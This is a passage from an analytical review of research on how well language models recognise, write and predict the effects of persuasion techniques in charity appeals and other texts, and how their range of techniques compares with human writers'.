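Caffier and colleagues left the temperature in the donation experiments at the default, which is 1 for OpenAI's models, so the setting itself did not push the model further toward the most common option. Post-training may have done so, since it can concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer options, but Zhang and colleagues leave post-training out of their analysis. A model that keeps choosing the most common option also uses fewer techniques than its sources use collectively.

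### Drawing on specialists

Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform the writers it imitates, and neither requires the writers' errors to be independent. The first is skill selection, which works when people write more about what they are good at. Suppose a hospital's fundraiser gets a 4% response to hospital appeals and 2% to animal appeals, and an animal shelter's fundraiser has the opposite record. Each averages 3% across the two causes. If each writes 90% of the appeals in their own field, a model that imitates each field's appeals gets 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 2% = 3.8% in both. If each writes half of the appeals in both fields, the model gets 3%, the same as each person's average.

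For two sources *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

> average of (*r*ₐ − *r*_b) × (*g*ₐ − *g*_b) > 0

Here *r* is how well a source does in a context, *g* is the probability that text in that context comes from that source, and the average is over the contexts in the test. This means the source that does better in a context must tend to supply more of the text there. In the paper's experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts who mostly kept to their own fields, even when each expert knew only a small part of the whole.

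Persuasion partly meets this condition. Relief agencies write most flood appeals and presumably know when urgency suits a flood, so a model could learn to match techniques to causes better than a writer who has worked for only one charity. But the amount a charity publishes also depends on its budget, and a large organisation with mediocre appeals can publish many more than a small one with excellent appeals. The model's advantage would be greatest across many causes. In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, every appeal was for cancer research, so skill selection could help less, although the model may still have drawn on different writers for different audiences.

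<ai_turn_1>
The second way is skill generalisation, in which a model combines knowledge from different sources. Say one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows who the mayor of that town is. Neither alone can name the mayor of the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on simple associations. When the model first wrote out the intermediate fact, here the town, its accuracy rose above 60%. The model had only a billion parameters, and today's models routinely work through intermediate steps before answering.
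</ai_turn_1>

This is the closest match to the hypothesis, which emphasizes combinations. A model could take deadlines from one group of fundraisers and stories from another, and write an appeal that neither group would have written. But two techniques that each raise donations may not work well together, whereas combining two correct facts in the mayor example guarantees a correct answer. For instance, a deadline straight after a child's story might strike readers as pushy.

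## Do models know these techniques, and can they tell which will work?

Experiments can show whether models have learned persuasion techniques. Researchers have asked models to label techniques in other people's writing, rewrite text as instructed, and predict which message will perform best in a trial. Models rewrite text well but label techniques inconsistently. They predict the results of survey experiments well, but not those of the commercial tests that most resemble a fundraiser's choice between two appeals.

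### Labeling techniques in other people's text

In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) gave 17 language models whole news articles and asked which of 14 propaganda techniques each article contained. Trained annotators had already marked the techniques. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't define them, so the models had to rely mostly on what they had already learned.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the annotators' labels that the model finds):

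> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, had a precision of 54% and a recall of 78%, for an F1 of 0.64. Scores for individual techniques varied much more:

| Technique | Best F1 of any model |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.95 |
| Name-calling | 0.82 |
| Flag-waving | 0.69 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.64 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.43 |
| Bandwagon | 0.21 |

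Bandwagon, the claim that readers should do something because everyone else does, is the closest of the 14 techniques to social proof. Appeals to fear overlap with urgency when the fear is of acting too late. None of the 14 is about stories.

Part of the gap between the scores for loaded language and bandwagon comes from how common each technique is. Loaded language is the most frequent technique in these articles. If 90% of them contained it, a program that gave every article that label without reading it would have a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95. For a technique found in 5% of articles, the same method would have an F1 of about 0.10. The high score for loaded language is therefore weak evidence of skill, and the score for bandwagon is a little better than it looks, though still poor.

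The models were no more careful when asked for explanations. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had to explain each label, its recall rose from 71% to 95% but its precision fell from 54% to 37%. If a model can give a reason for almost any label, its explanations don't show that it recognises the technique.

The newest models in the study date from 2025, and newer models generally did better than older ones, so today's would probably score higher. But disagreement among people limits how high any score can go. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), human readers agreed closely on whether an article was propaganda at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For single techniques, the researchers compared people's labels with those of classifiers trained for the task. Agreement was 0.70 to 0.75 for loaded language but only 0.03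 to 0.37 for doubt, so they dropped doubt from their analysis. Labeling techniques is also difficult in other languages. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports moderate results for models that labeled sentences without any training examples.

*A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's labels with those of individual people. The researchers had GPT-4o argue both sides of 146 contentious issues, with instructions to use or avoid one of four strategies: causal reasoning, evidence, emotion and moral principle. This produced 11,420 short arguments. Five copies of GPT-4o, each assigned the profile of a different American, then rated how much each argument used each strategy. The researchers also trained 355 college-educated people to rate a sample of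 the arguments.

The human raters agreed little. Their average kappa was 0.15 on a five-point scale and 0.32 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. One person's ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with the average of the other people's, while a single GPT-4o rater's had a correlation of 0.51, so GPT-4o was a better guide than one reader to what readers in general see in an argument.

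But GPT-4o had also written the arguments, and text written to display a strategy may be easier to label than ordinary prose. Ji and colleagues checked this with a smaller model they had trained on GPT-4o's ratings. Its scores still had correlations of 0.57 to 0.62 with human ratings on real US presidential debates, but it did worse on requests for charity donations. Other researchers had already labeled these requests by strategy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored those labeled as personal stories only 0.16 higher for emotion than the rest, and those labeled as logical appeals only 0.05 higher for causal reasoning, whereas slippery-slope arguments in presidential debates scored 0.41 higher for causal reasoning. The categories don't match exactly, since a personal story can be unemotional, but the small model was clearly worse at identifying strategies outside debate.

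### Writing to order

A model that is poor at labeling social proof in a news article may still be able to write it. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) tested how well models can make a text more or less persuasive. They took short texts from five sources, including clickbait, presidential debates and conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. GPT-4, LLaMA3 and Mixtral rewrote half of the texts to sound more persuasive and half to sound less persuasive, keeping about the same length. Three people with degrees in the arts or humanities then compared each original with its rewrite, for 2,697 pairs in total. They chose the more persuasive version and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

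Readers' choices nearly always matched the instruction to make a text less persuasive. They matched the instruction to make it more persuasive less often, except in the donation conversations. For r/ChangeMyView posts, readers' choices had no clear relation to the instruction to make the text more persuasive. One likely reason is that Pauli and colleagues picked texts that were already persuasive, which left more to remove than to add.

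They then trained a scoring model on the human judgements and used it to test five language models on 200 new texts. All five could make the style more or less persuasive. When asked only to paraphrase, they made the text less persuasive on average, and human readers confirmed this for LLaMA3. Any loose paraphrase of a striking headline is likely to be blander than the original, so the drop isn't necessarily a sign that the models are cautious.

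The role assigned to the model also affected how persuasive its language was. As a tabloid journalist, LLaMA3 tended to make texts more persuasive even when told only to paraphrase them, and an "extreme right-wing politician" used more persuasive language than a centre-right one. This fits the idea that a prompt selects a kind of author, along with that author's techniques.

The readers judged how persuasive the language sounded, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Pauli and colleagues compared word overlap, readability and parts of speech, and found no notable differences, but they did not identify which techniques the models had added or removed. A "more persuasive" version might therefore contain a new appeal to what the neighbours are doing, or just stronger adjectives.

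The debates by Ji and colleagues are better evidence that models can produce a named strategy. Human raters saw much more of a strategy in arguments when the model had been told to use it than when it had been told to avoid it. GPT-4o's own ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.79 to 0.86, depending on the strategy. However, a second copy of the model checked each argument and could send it back for revision up to twice, so first drafts may have followed the instructions less closely than the final versions did.

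A model can also produce techniques that the prompt doesn't name. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, had 12 models argue about issues such as abortion and the death penalty. One prompt asked for emotional arguments, another for rational ones, and a baseline prompt just asked for arguments. They used software to measure the share of words in psychological categories such as sadness or certainty. Four researchers also checked a sample of 517 replies to the emotional and rational prompts for Cialdini's six principles. A principle counted as present if at least three of them saw it.

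The emotional prompt increased emotional wording, to 11% of all words for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more words associated with thinking, such as words for insight and certainty, than the rational prompt did. Words expressing anger were more common under the rational prompt. As expected, words for cause and effect were rarer under the emotional prompt in all but two models. Word counts are a crude measure, since a text can use "because" without giving a good reason.

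The hand-coded results are more useful. Replies to the emotional prompt contained more social proof, scarcity, liking and commitment than replies to the rational prompt, which relied on authority and social proof. A general request for emotion therefore produced specific techniques, including social proof and scarcity, the two principles closest to the hypothesis's social proof and urgency. Scarcity was still rare, appearing in 8% of the sample, compared with 59% for social proof. The comparison with the baseline is harder to interpret, because the emotional and rational prompts also described the reader's gender and personality and the baseline did not.

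*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) ties rewriting more closely to results by using 1.57 million pairs of texts from natural experiments on social media. Models must rewrite the unpersuasive text in a pair to make it persuasive while keeping its meaning. Larger models generally did better. Smaller ones improved significantly with training on such data, so they had not already learned all they could.

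### Reading strategies from a model's activations

Answers and rewrites show only what comes out of a model. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property of the text from these numbers. For persuasion strategies it computes

> probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one point in the text. *W* and *b* turn it into one score per strategy, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, not the language model.

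Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to distinguish logical, emotional and credibility appeals. About 100 conversations per strategy, written by GPT-4o, were enough to train it. They applied the probe to real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. In one, the probe's probability of a credibility appeal peaked at turns 11, 17 and 19, where the persuader had made such appeals. It was also moderately high before turn 10, where the persuader had made no clear credibility appeals.

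A GPT-4 model and a human annotator agreed only weakly on the strategies (a kappa of 0.33), so the researchers could not just count the probe's right answers. Instead they measured how close its mix of strategies came to that of GPT-4.1-Nano, a cheap variant of a larger model. At most points in the conversations, the probe came closer than Llama did when asked directly for the strategy. But GPT-4.1-Nano was an imperfect reference. It classed many opening turns as emotional appeals, possibly because it mistook greetings for them.

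A second probe, which estimated whether the persuasion was succeeding, made a similar mistake. Its estimate fell sharply when one person refused to donate, then rose again at "Have a nice day!"

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a strategy in a form that a simple formula can extract, but not that the model uses this information when it writes. The probe may also be responding to something that accompanies a strategy, such as friendly words or the name of an organisation. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the writing changes, as Radford and colleagues did when they set the value of a unit that tracked a reviewer's attitude. Jaipersaud and colleagues only read the activations while Llama processed conversations it had not written. Their result is therefore better evidence that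 models recognise strategies than that they use them in writing. It also suggests that a model can contain more information about strategy than its answers reveal.

### Predicting which message will win

Predicting an effect is harder than naming or writing a technique, and the results depend heavily on the kind of experiment.

Models are best at predicting which messages will work in survey experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects on more than 105,000 Americans. They had GPT-4 answer as various kinds of people would, with and without each message, and used the difference in average answers as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

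GPT-4 could have learned some of these results from published papers. But *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training text. This is the best evidence that a model can predict effects it wasn't trained on.

The team published a larger version of the study in *Nature* in 2026. In an article about it, the economist Steve Bickley stresses that GPT-4 often ranked the treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone, so the model and the people must have made partly different errors. The *Nature* version also covers 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once. Correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower there, but comparable to those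 of pooled expert forecasts.

Other survey studies agree more on the direction of effects than on their size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in an experiment on how accurate people judge information to be, but not consistently their size. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts for a study of emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Forecasting seems to have improved quickly between model generations, though this is one study and it wasn't about persuasive messages.

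Experts' forecasts are sometimes an easy standard to meet. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared scientists' forecasts with those of very simple models for several large experiments, including one that tested 22 sets of text messages encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. The scientists did no better than the simple models, one of which predicted that no message would have any effect.

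People's behaviour is harder to predict than their survey answers. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* notes that GPT-4's predictions correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments, which measure real behaviour such as donating or clicking. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a better result, 78% accuracy. But the task was to predict the conclusions of published papers, which may have been in the training text, and the models did worse on experiments involving social norms, which social proof relies on.

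Headline tests are closer to a fundraiser's problem, because the versions differ only in wording. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy ran thousands of tests that showed different readers different headlines for the same article. According to *LOLA* (2024), models that saw some example tests in the prompt picked the headline with the most clicks per view in only 38% to 40% of tests, where guessing among four headlines would succeed in 25%. *LOLA* concludes that prompting a model can't usefully replace such tests. The results were years old when researchers tested the models, so some could have been in the training text, but that would have helped the models and can't explain why they did badly.

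*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used the same data to examine one device, phrasing the headline as a question, which lowered the click rate by 0.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly predicted a drop but underestimated it at 0.045 points. GPT-4 had overestimated effects in surveys, so no single correction would make models' forecasts accurate.

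*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports the least encouraging results. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells forecasts of A/B tests. Gemini 3 Flash was shown screenshots of both versions of a web page from each of 330 real tests and asked to pick the one that had persuaded more visitors. The kappa between its picks and the actual winners was 0.14. In nearly half of the tests, the difference between the versions was not statistically significant. On the tests with a significant difference, kappa was 0.11, too low to rule out chance. A larger Gemini model did no better.

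Dooskin used kappa because most of the recorded winners were the new version of the page, so always choosing the new version would be right about three quarters of the time. In a later set of 33 tests on which all the model's repeated votes agreed, the new version had won 31. The model picked the old version six times, always wrongly, so it was right in 25 of 33 cases, or 76%. Someone choosing at random, but as often in favour of the old version as the model was, would have been right in

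> (31/33 × 27/33) + (2/33 × 6/33) = 78%

of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about −0.1. An accuracy of 76% sounds respectable, but here it was slightly worse than chance. Thirty-three tests are too few to show that the model's confident predictions are worthless, and in the earlier data they had done better than the rest.

Fifteen human experts also scored about zero against the real outcomes but agreed with one another fairly well (0.53). Models with different prompts agreed with each other even more closely (0.74 to 0.88). Dooskin's explanation is that the models learned the same folk wisdom about web design that the experts believe. In one case, every vote went to an interactive introduction that engaged visitors gradually, but a plain sign-up page had won. The record of winners came from an outside agency that helps websites persuade visitors, and the model agreed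 with it more where the test result was uncertain, which is where the record is most likely to reflect opinion.

We would expect this from a model trained on practitioners' writing when practitioners share mistaken beliefs. The test library was proprietary, so the model is unlikely to have seen the results. But web pages differ in layout as well as wording, so a model might do better with plain text.

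The same kind of system does well with surveys and badly here, possibly because survey experiments cover many subjects and include both strong and weak treatments. Part of the 0.85 correlation may come from telling experiments with large effects from those with small effects. A charity choosing between two decent versions of the same appeal has a harder problem, because the difference between them is often tiny.

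Further training can improve models' predictions of how people respond. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. For studies outside the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with people's responses. The models therefore still had a good deal to learn about how people react after pretraining and ordinary post-training.

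### How much have models learned?

Models can use persuasion techniques when asked, and this is the best supported of the three senses of learning. The evidence is strongest for broad strategies such as emotional or moral argument, weaker for social proof, and weakest for urgency, since no study here asked a model for a deadline and checked whether it suited the cause.

The evidence that models can recognize these techniques is mixed. GPT-4o rates broad strategies at least as well as an individual reader, but the models tested on news were poor at finding bandwagon appeals, and a classifier trained on GPT-4o's ratings did poorly on donation requests.

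There is good evidence that models can predict which messages will work in survey experiments, but little evidence that they can predict small differences in real behaviour. A model that can rank messages may not use this ability when it writes. A developer could have it draft ten appeals, predict the effect of each and keep the best, but a model asked for one appeal may just write a typical one.

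Models' poor predictions of which techniques will work matter for the hypothesis only if the training text is a poor guide to what works. Dooskin's results suggest it may be, because the experts could not predict what would work best either, and people like them presumably write much of the advice that models learn from.

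## Do models use a wider range of techniques than a human writer?

No one has compared one model's repertoire with one human writer's. The closest studies pool many people, and they suggest that models can use many techniques but rely on a few most of the time. There is less evidence about individual people, and it doesn't clearly support the idea that their repertoires are narrow.

### Three measures of range

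A writer's range can mean all the techniques the writer knows, the number of different techniques in a single appeal, or how evenly the writer uses techniques over many appeals. The hypothesis is about the first of these. The three can differ a great deal. For example, a fundraiser might know thirty techniques and still use the same few in every letter.

A simple count is a poor measure of spread, because a technique that appears in one letter out of a thousand counts as much as one that appears in all of them. The effective number of techniques corrects for this:

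> effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is technique *i*'s share of all the writer's uses of techniques. The part in brackets is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is. A writer who uses five techniques equally often has an effective number of 5, and using some of the five more than others lowers it.

Suppose a human writer uses three techniques 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03, so the effective number of techniques is e^1.03, or 2.8. Suppose a model uses ten techniques, one of them 70% of the time and the other nine equally often for the rest. Its entropy is 0.25 + 1.02 = 1.27, so its effective number is 3.6. The model uses more than three times as many techniques, but its effective number is only about a quarter higher. If the share of its most common technique rose to 85%, its effective number would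 fall to 2.1, below the human writer's.

### The audit of everyday conversations

The largest comparison of models and people is the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums (on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things) and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model played a user who asked the question and then replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3) played the assistant, once with a neutral prompt and once with instructions to be persuasive, which produced 6,000 conversations. For the human side, the researchers collected 372 top comments from the same posts.

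Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled up to three techniques in each text, choosing from a catalogue of 40. It found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 model turns, but in only 63.4% of the human replies. Models used 35 of the 40 techniques and people used 27. Threats were the only technique that people used and models did not. Models used time pressure and injunctive norms, but rarely.

The models' wider range came with a strong preference for one technique, the logical appeal:

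| Technique | Human replies | Models, neutral prompt | Models told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 23% | 69% | 77% |
| Framing | 5% | 34% | 53% |
| Reflective thinking | 3% | 21% | 4% |

Reflective thinking means asking questions that lead people to work out their own reasons. Models also cited evidence and offered encouragement more often than people did. Negative emotion was 10 percentage points more common in people's replies, and testimony from non-experts was 8 points more common.

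Logical appeals were less common in human replies than in the models' partly because many human replies contained no technique. But even among the roughly 236 that did, only 36% made a logical appeal. The human replies were therefore less dominated by a single technique, although the audit doesn't report all the shares needed to calculate an effective number of techniques.

The mix of techniques varied much more with the topic than with the simulated user's behavior, and it hardly changed across the 15 user styles. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53% of model turns, compared with 20% overall, and logical appeals were less common. A model's apparent range can therefore depend on how many topics the researchers include, and this audit had only four.

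### What happens when models try to persuade

Models told to persuade relied even more on logical appeals and framing, and mostly stopped asking users to reflect. In every model except Qwen3, the use of at least one technique rose by more than 20 percentage points. Trying to persuade seems to have made the models more assertive, but there is little sign that they used a wider range of techniques.

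The prompt may have encouraged this, because it described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and instructed it to convince the user that its answer was correct. A logical explanation is an obvious way to do that, and setting a deadline would make little sense.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found a similar preference. It used a language model to identify the three main strategies in persuasive messages written by other models, choosing from a list of eight that included emotion, scarcity and reciprocity. In most cases the messages relied on strategies such as evidence, credibility and impact.

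Models favor other techniques on other tasks. In *When Agents Persuade*, researchers asked models to write propaganda. GPT-4o appealed to fear four times as often as human propagandists did, and Mistral Small 3 twice as often. Both models and Llama 3.1 also used more flag-waving than the humans did. So the models' preference for logic in the audit isn't a fixed limit on what they can write.

Older research also found that models argue more formally than people. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalysed an Anthropic experiment in which arguments by Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, were about as persuasive as arguments by people. The arguments covered 56 claims, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. Claude's arguments took about one more year of schooling to read (grade 13.3 against 12.2) and contained more moral words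 (12.1 per argument against 9.9). The overall balance of positive and negative words was almost identical.

Carrasco-Farré also measured word variety with a formula equivalent to the effective number. Claude's arguments had an effective vocabulary of 111 words, and people's had 103. The difference is small, and a larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of techniques, since a writer can make the same logical appeal in many different words. The statistical tests probably also overstate how certain the differences are. All the word counts given as examples are multiples of three ("suffering" appears 111 times in Claude's arguments and 9 times in people's), which suggests that the analysis counted each argument once for every person who rated it.

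### Problems with comparing 35 techniques and 27

The audit's counts seem to support the hypothesis, but they come from samples of very different sizes. A larger sample will contain more of the rare techniques even if both groups have the same repertoire. Suppose that models and people both use the same 35 techniques, 23 of them often and the other 12 in only one text in a thousand. The chance that a sample of *n* texts contains a particular rare technique is

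> 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a technique appears in 1 of every 1,000 texts, the chance of finding it at least once is 99.95% in 7,657 model turns and 31% in 372 human replies. If 12 of the 35 techniques were this rare for both models and humans, and the other 23 were common enough to appear in both samples, we would expect to find all 35 in the model turns but only about 27 (23 + 12 × 0.31) in the human replies. These match the counts in the audit. The assumed frequencies are invented, but they show that sample size alone could explain the gap. A fairer method would be to draw 372 model turns at random many times and average the number of techniques found in each draw.

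Model turns may also have had more room for techniques, because assistants tend to write long answers while a popular Reddit comment can be a single line.

Pooling distorts the comparison in the other direction. The 372 replies presumably come from hundreds of people, and one person may use a deadline while another tells a story. The count of 27 covers all of them, so a single commenter's range could be much smaller. The count of 35 also combines five models from five developers. A comparison that fits the hypothesis would have one model and one person write the same number of texts on the same topics.

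Labeling errors add to the uncertainty. Poungpeth and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against those of two experts on a small sample of texts. Gemini's precision was 58% on model turns and 61% on Reddit comments, so roughly four in ten of its labels matched neither expert's. A single wrong label is enough to add a technique to the count. With up to three labels a turn, the model text could have received almost 23,000 labels, of which thousands may have been wrong. The human replies could have received at most 1,116, which left fewer chances for error.

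The experts probably disagreed most about rare techniques in the model text. Their kappa was 0.85 when every label counted equally but 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which gives rare techniques more weight. Whether the total is 27 or 35 depends on these rare techniques.

The large gap in logical appeals is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on rare techniques. The audit is therefore better evidence that models favour certain techniques than that they use a wider range of them.

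### How many techniques does one person use?

The best data on individual persuaders come from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which paired up online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. The resulting dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations, in which each person had to take at least ten turns. Research assistants labeled every sentence the persuaders wrote in 300 of these conversations, using a scheme of ten strategies that included logical and emotional appeals, personal stories, asking for a small gift first, and promising to donate themselves.

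The persuaders used all ten strategies. The most common, pointing to the charity's credibility, made up 30% of the sentences that contained a strategy. The effective number of strategies was 8.0, close to the maximum of ten, but this figure is for all 300 conversations combined.

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) counted the strategies in each conversation. Qwen3 gave each of the persuaders' 10,600 turns in the full set one label from a list of 41 strategies plus labels for greetings and other small talk. As a group, the persuaders used 36 of the 41 strategies, with an effective number of about 15. The average conversation contained only 4.4 strategies.

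The difference between the average person's 4.4 strategies and the group's 36 is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears, because the conversations were short. On average, only 5.8 of a persuader's turns contained a persuasion strategy, and each of those turns had one label, so a typical persuader could have used at most about six different strategies. If we drew six of these labels at random from all the conversations, we'd expect just under five different strategies, so an individual persuader was almost as varied as a random mixture of everyone's turns.

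Wang and colleagues gave the persuaders tips on different strategies, with example sentences, so the persuaders may have used a wider range than they otherwise would have. Labeling errors could also make a conversation look more varied than it was. An expert who reviewed 100 of Qwen3's labels found 84 correct.

People also know more techniques than they use in one conversation. The 1,285 participants filled 2,034 places, so many must have taken part more than once. Combining each persuader's conversations would give a better estimate of how many techniques that person knew, but this isn't possible because the released data don't identify participants.

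### The same task with a model

Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, gave GPT-4o the same fundraising task. The model chose a strategy from a list before writing each turn, and another copy of GPT-4o played the potential donor. One list had the ten strategies from the human conversations and another had 31. The researchers tried each list with and without descriptions of the strategies. They report the entropy of the model's choices, which converts to an effective number:

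| Persuader | Strategies on the list | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| People, 300 conversations pooled | 10 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o, names only | 10 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o, names and descriptions | 10 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, names only | 31 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o, names and descriptions | 31 | 7.9 |

Given only the names of the ten techniques, GPT-4o made an emotional appeal in 49% of its turns and first asked for a small gift in another 22%. The sharp contrast with the logical style in the audit again suggests that the task determines which techniques a model uses most. In both cases, the model relied heavily on a few techniques.

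Adding descriptions made GPT-4o's choices more even, as did the longer list, though it still used the equivalent of only seven or eight of the 31 strategies. Part of a model's apparent narrowness therefore comes from the prompt. The figures for people and GPT-4o aren't strictly comparable, because research assistants labeled the people's sentences afterwards, while GPT-4o named its own strategy in advance. GPT-4o's conversations were also in Japanese, and its choices among the strategies it used were somewhat more even when the experiment was repeated in English.

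The 31-strategy list included social proof and time pressure, two of the hypothesis's three techniques, but GPT-4o seldom chose them. When the list gave only the strategies' names, GPT-4o used social proof in 5.4% of turns and time pressure in 4.2%. With descriptions, these rates fell to 0.4% and 1.6%. People seldom used the techniques either. In the labels by Petrova and colleagues, social proof and storytelling each account for about 3% of the turns that contained a strategy. Urgency accounts for 0.3%, or 17 turns in over a thousand conversations. Few amateur persuaders seem to think of urgency, at least when no real deadline exists. GPT-4o used it more often than they did, but only when given a list that included it.

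In a separate test, Nozue and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 situations, from 35 areas of life, in which it had to persuade someone. Of the strategies they had added to the original ten, it used 80% at least once. It never used the door-in-the-face technique, which starts with a large request so that a smaller one seems reasonable. The researchers had used language models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, to draw up the list of strategies. The test is decent evidence that models know a wide range of techniques and can choose among them when a prompt lists them. But a person could also consult a list, and no one has tested how many of these strategies a professional fundraiser can use.

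More variety did not reliably make GPT-4o more successful. Adding descriptions to the ten-strategy list increased variety, but the share of simulated donors who agreed to give fell from 76% to 71%. With the 31-strategy list, 83% agreed, with or without descriptions. Since the donors were also GPT-4o, these results may not apply to people.

### Do people narrow their range when they try to persuade?

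The Reddit commenters in the audit weren't necessarily trying to persuade anyone, and people write differently when they are. *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language* (*Psychological Science*) reports that people who intend to persuade spontaneously choose more emotional words. In one experiment, they did so even when an emotional appeal might backfire. The paper also reports direct evidence that people associate persuasion with emotion in memory.

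This gives the hypothesis a plausible mechanism. If most people turn to emotion as soon as they try to persuade, a person who knows many techniques may use only a few. A model that chose more freely among its techniques would then have an advantage. In the audit, however, instructions to persuade pushed models further towards the techniques they already favoured. Both people and models seem to favour certain techniques when they try to persuade, and the evidence doesn't show which have the stronger habit.

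Writing can become more emotional without using fewer techniques. Stories, appeals to guilt and descriptions of a worsening emergency can all be emotional, but most catalogues count them as different techniques. To find out whether the intention to persuade narrows a person's range, researchers would have to label the techniques in the texts as well as measure how emotional the words are.

### Do models write the same thing every time?

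A model's spread across texts also depends on how much its answers to the same request differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers per model to each. It converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

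Different models sometimes write promotional text with the same wording. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and self-help, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our". If the same is true of donation appeals, a charity that asks several models for ideas may get much the same appeal from each.

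The similarity scores exaggerate the problem, however. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) note that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs they examined scored above 0.8 despite expressing different ideas, such as one answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Models do seem to repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

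Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the ideas themselves, which is closer to counting techniques. They asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. The 750 answers contained 37 different comparisons, but 80.5% of the answers included a comparison to a river. The effective number of comparisons, which accounts for how often each one appeared, was 6.2.

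Even this figure is higher than a user would normally see, because 132 answers offered several metaphors. The 617 answers that gave only one contained 11 different comparisons, but 85% used the river, so the effective number was 1.9. The models could produce dozens of comparisons, but they usually repeated the same one when they gave only one. A model that can use 35 persuasion techniques could be similarly repetitive when it writes a single appeal.

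Rewording the prompt can reduce this repetition somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings on 12 topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The best rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this increase could be due to chance.

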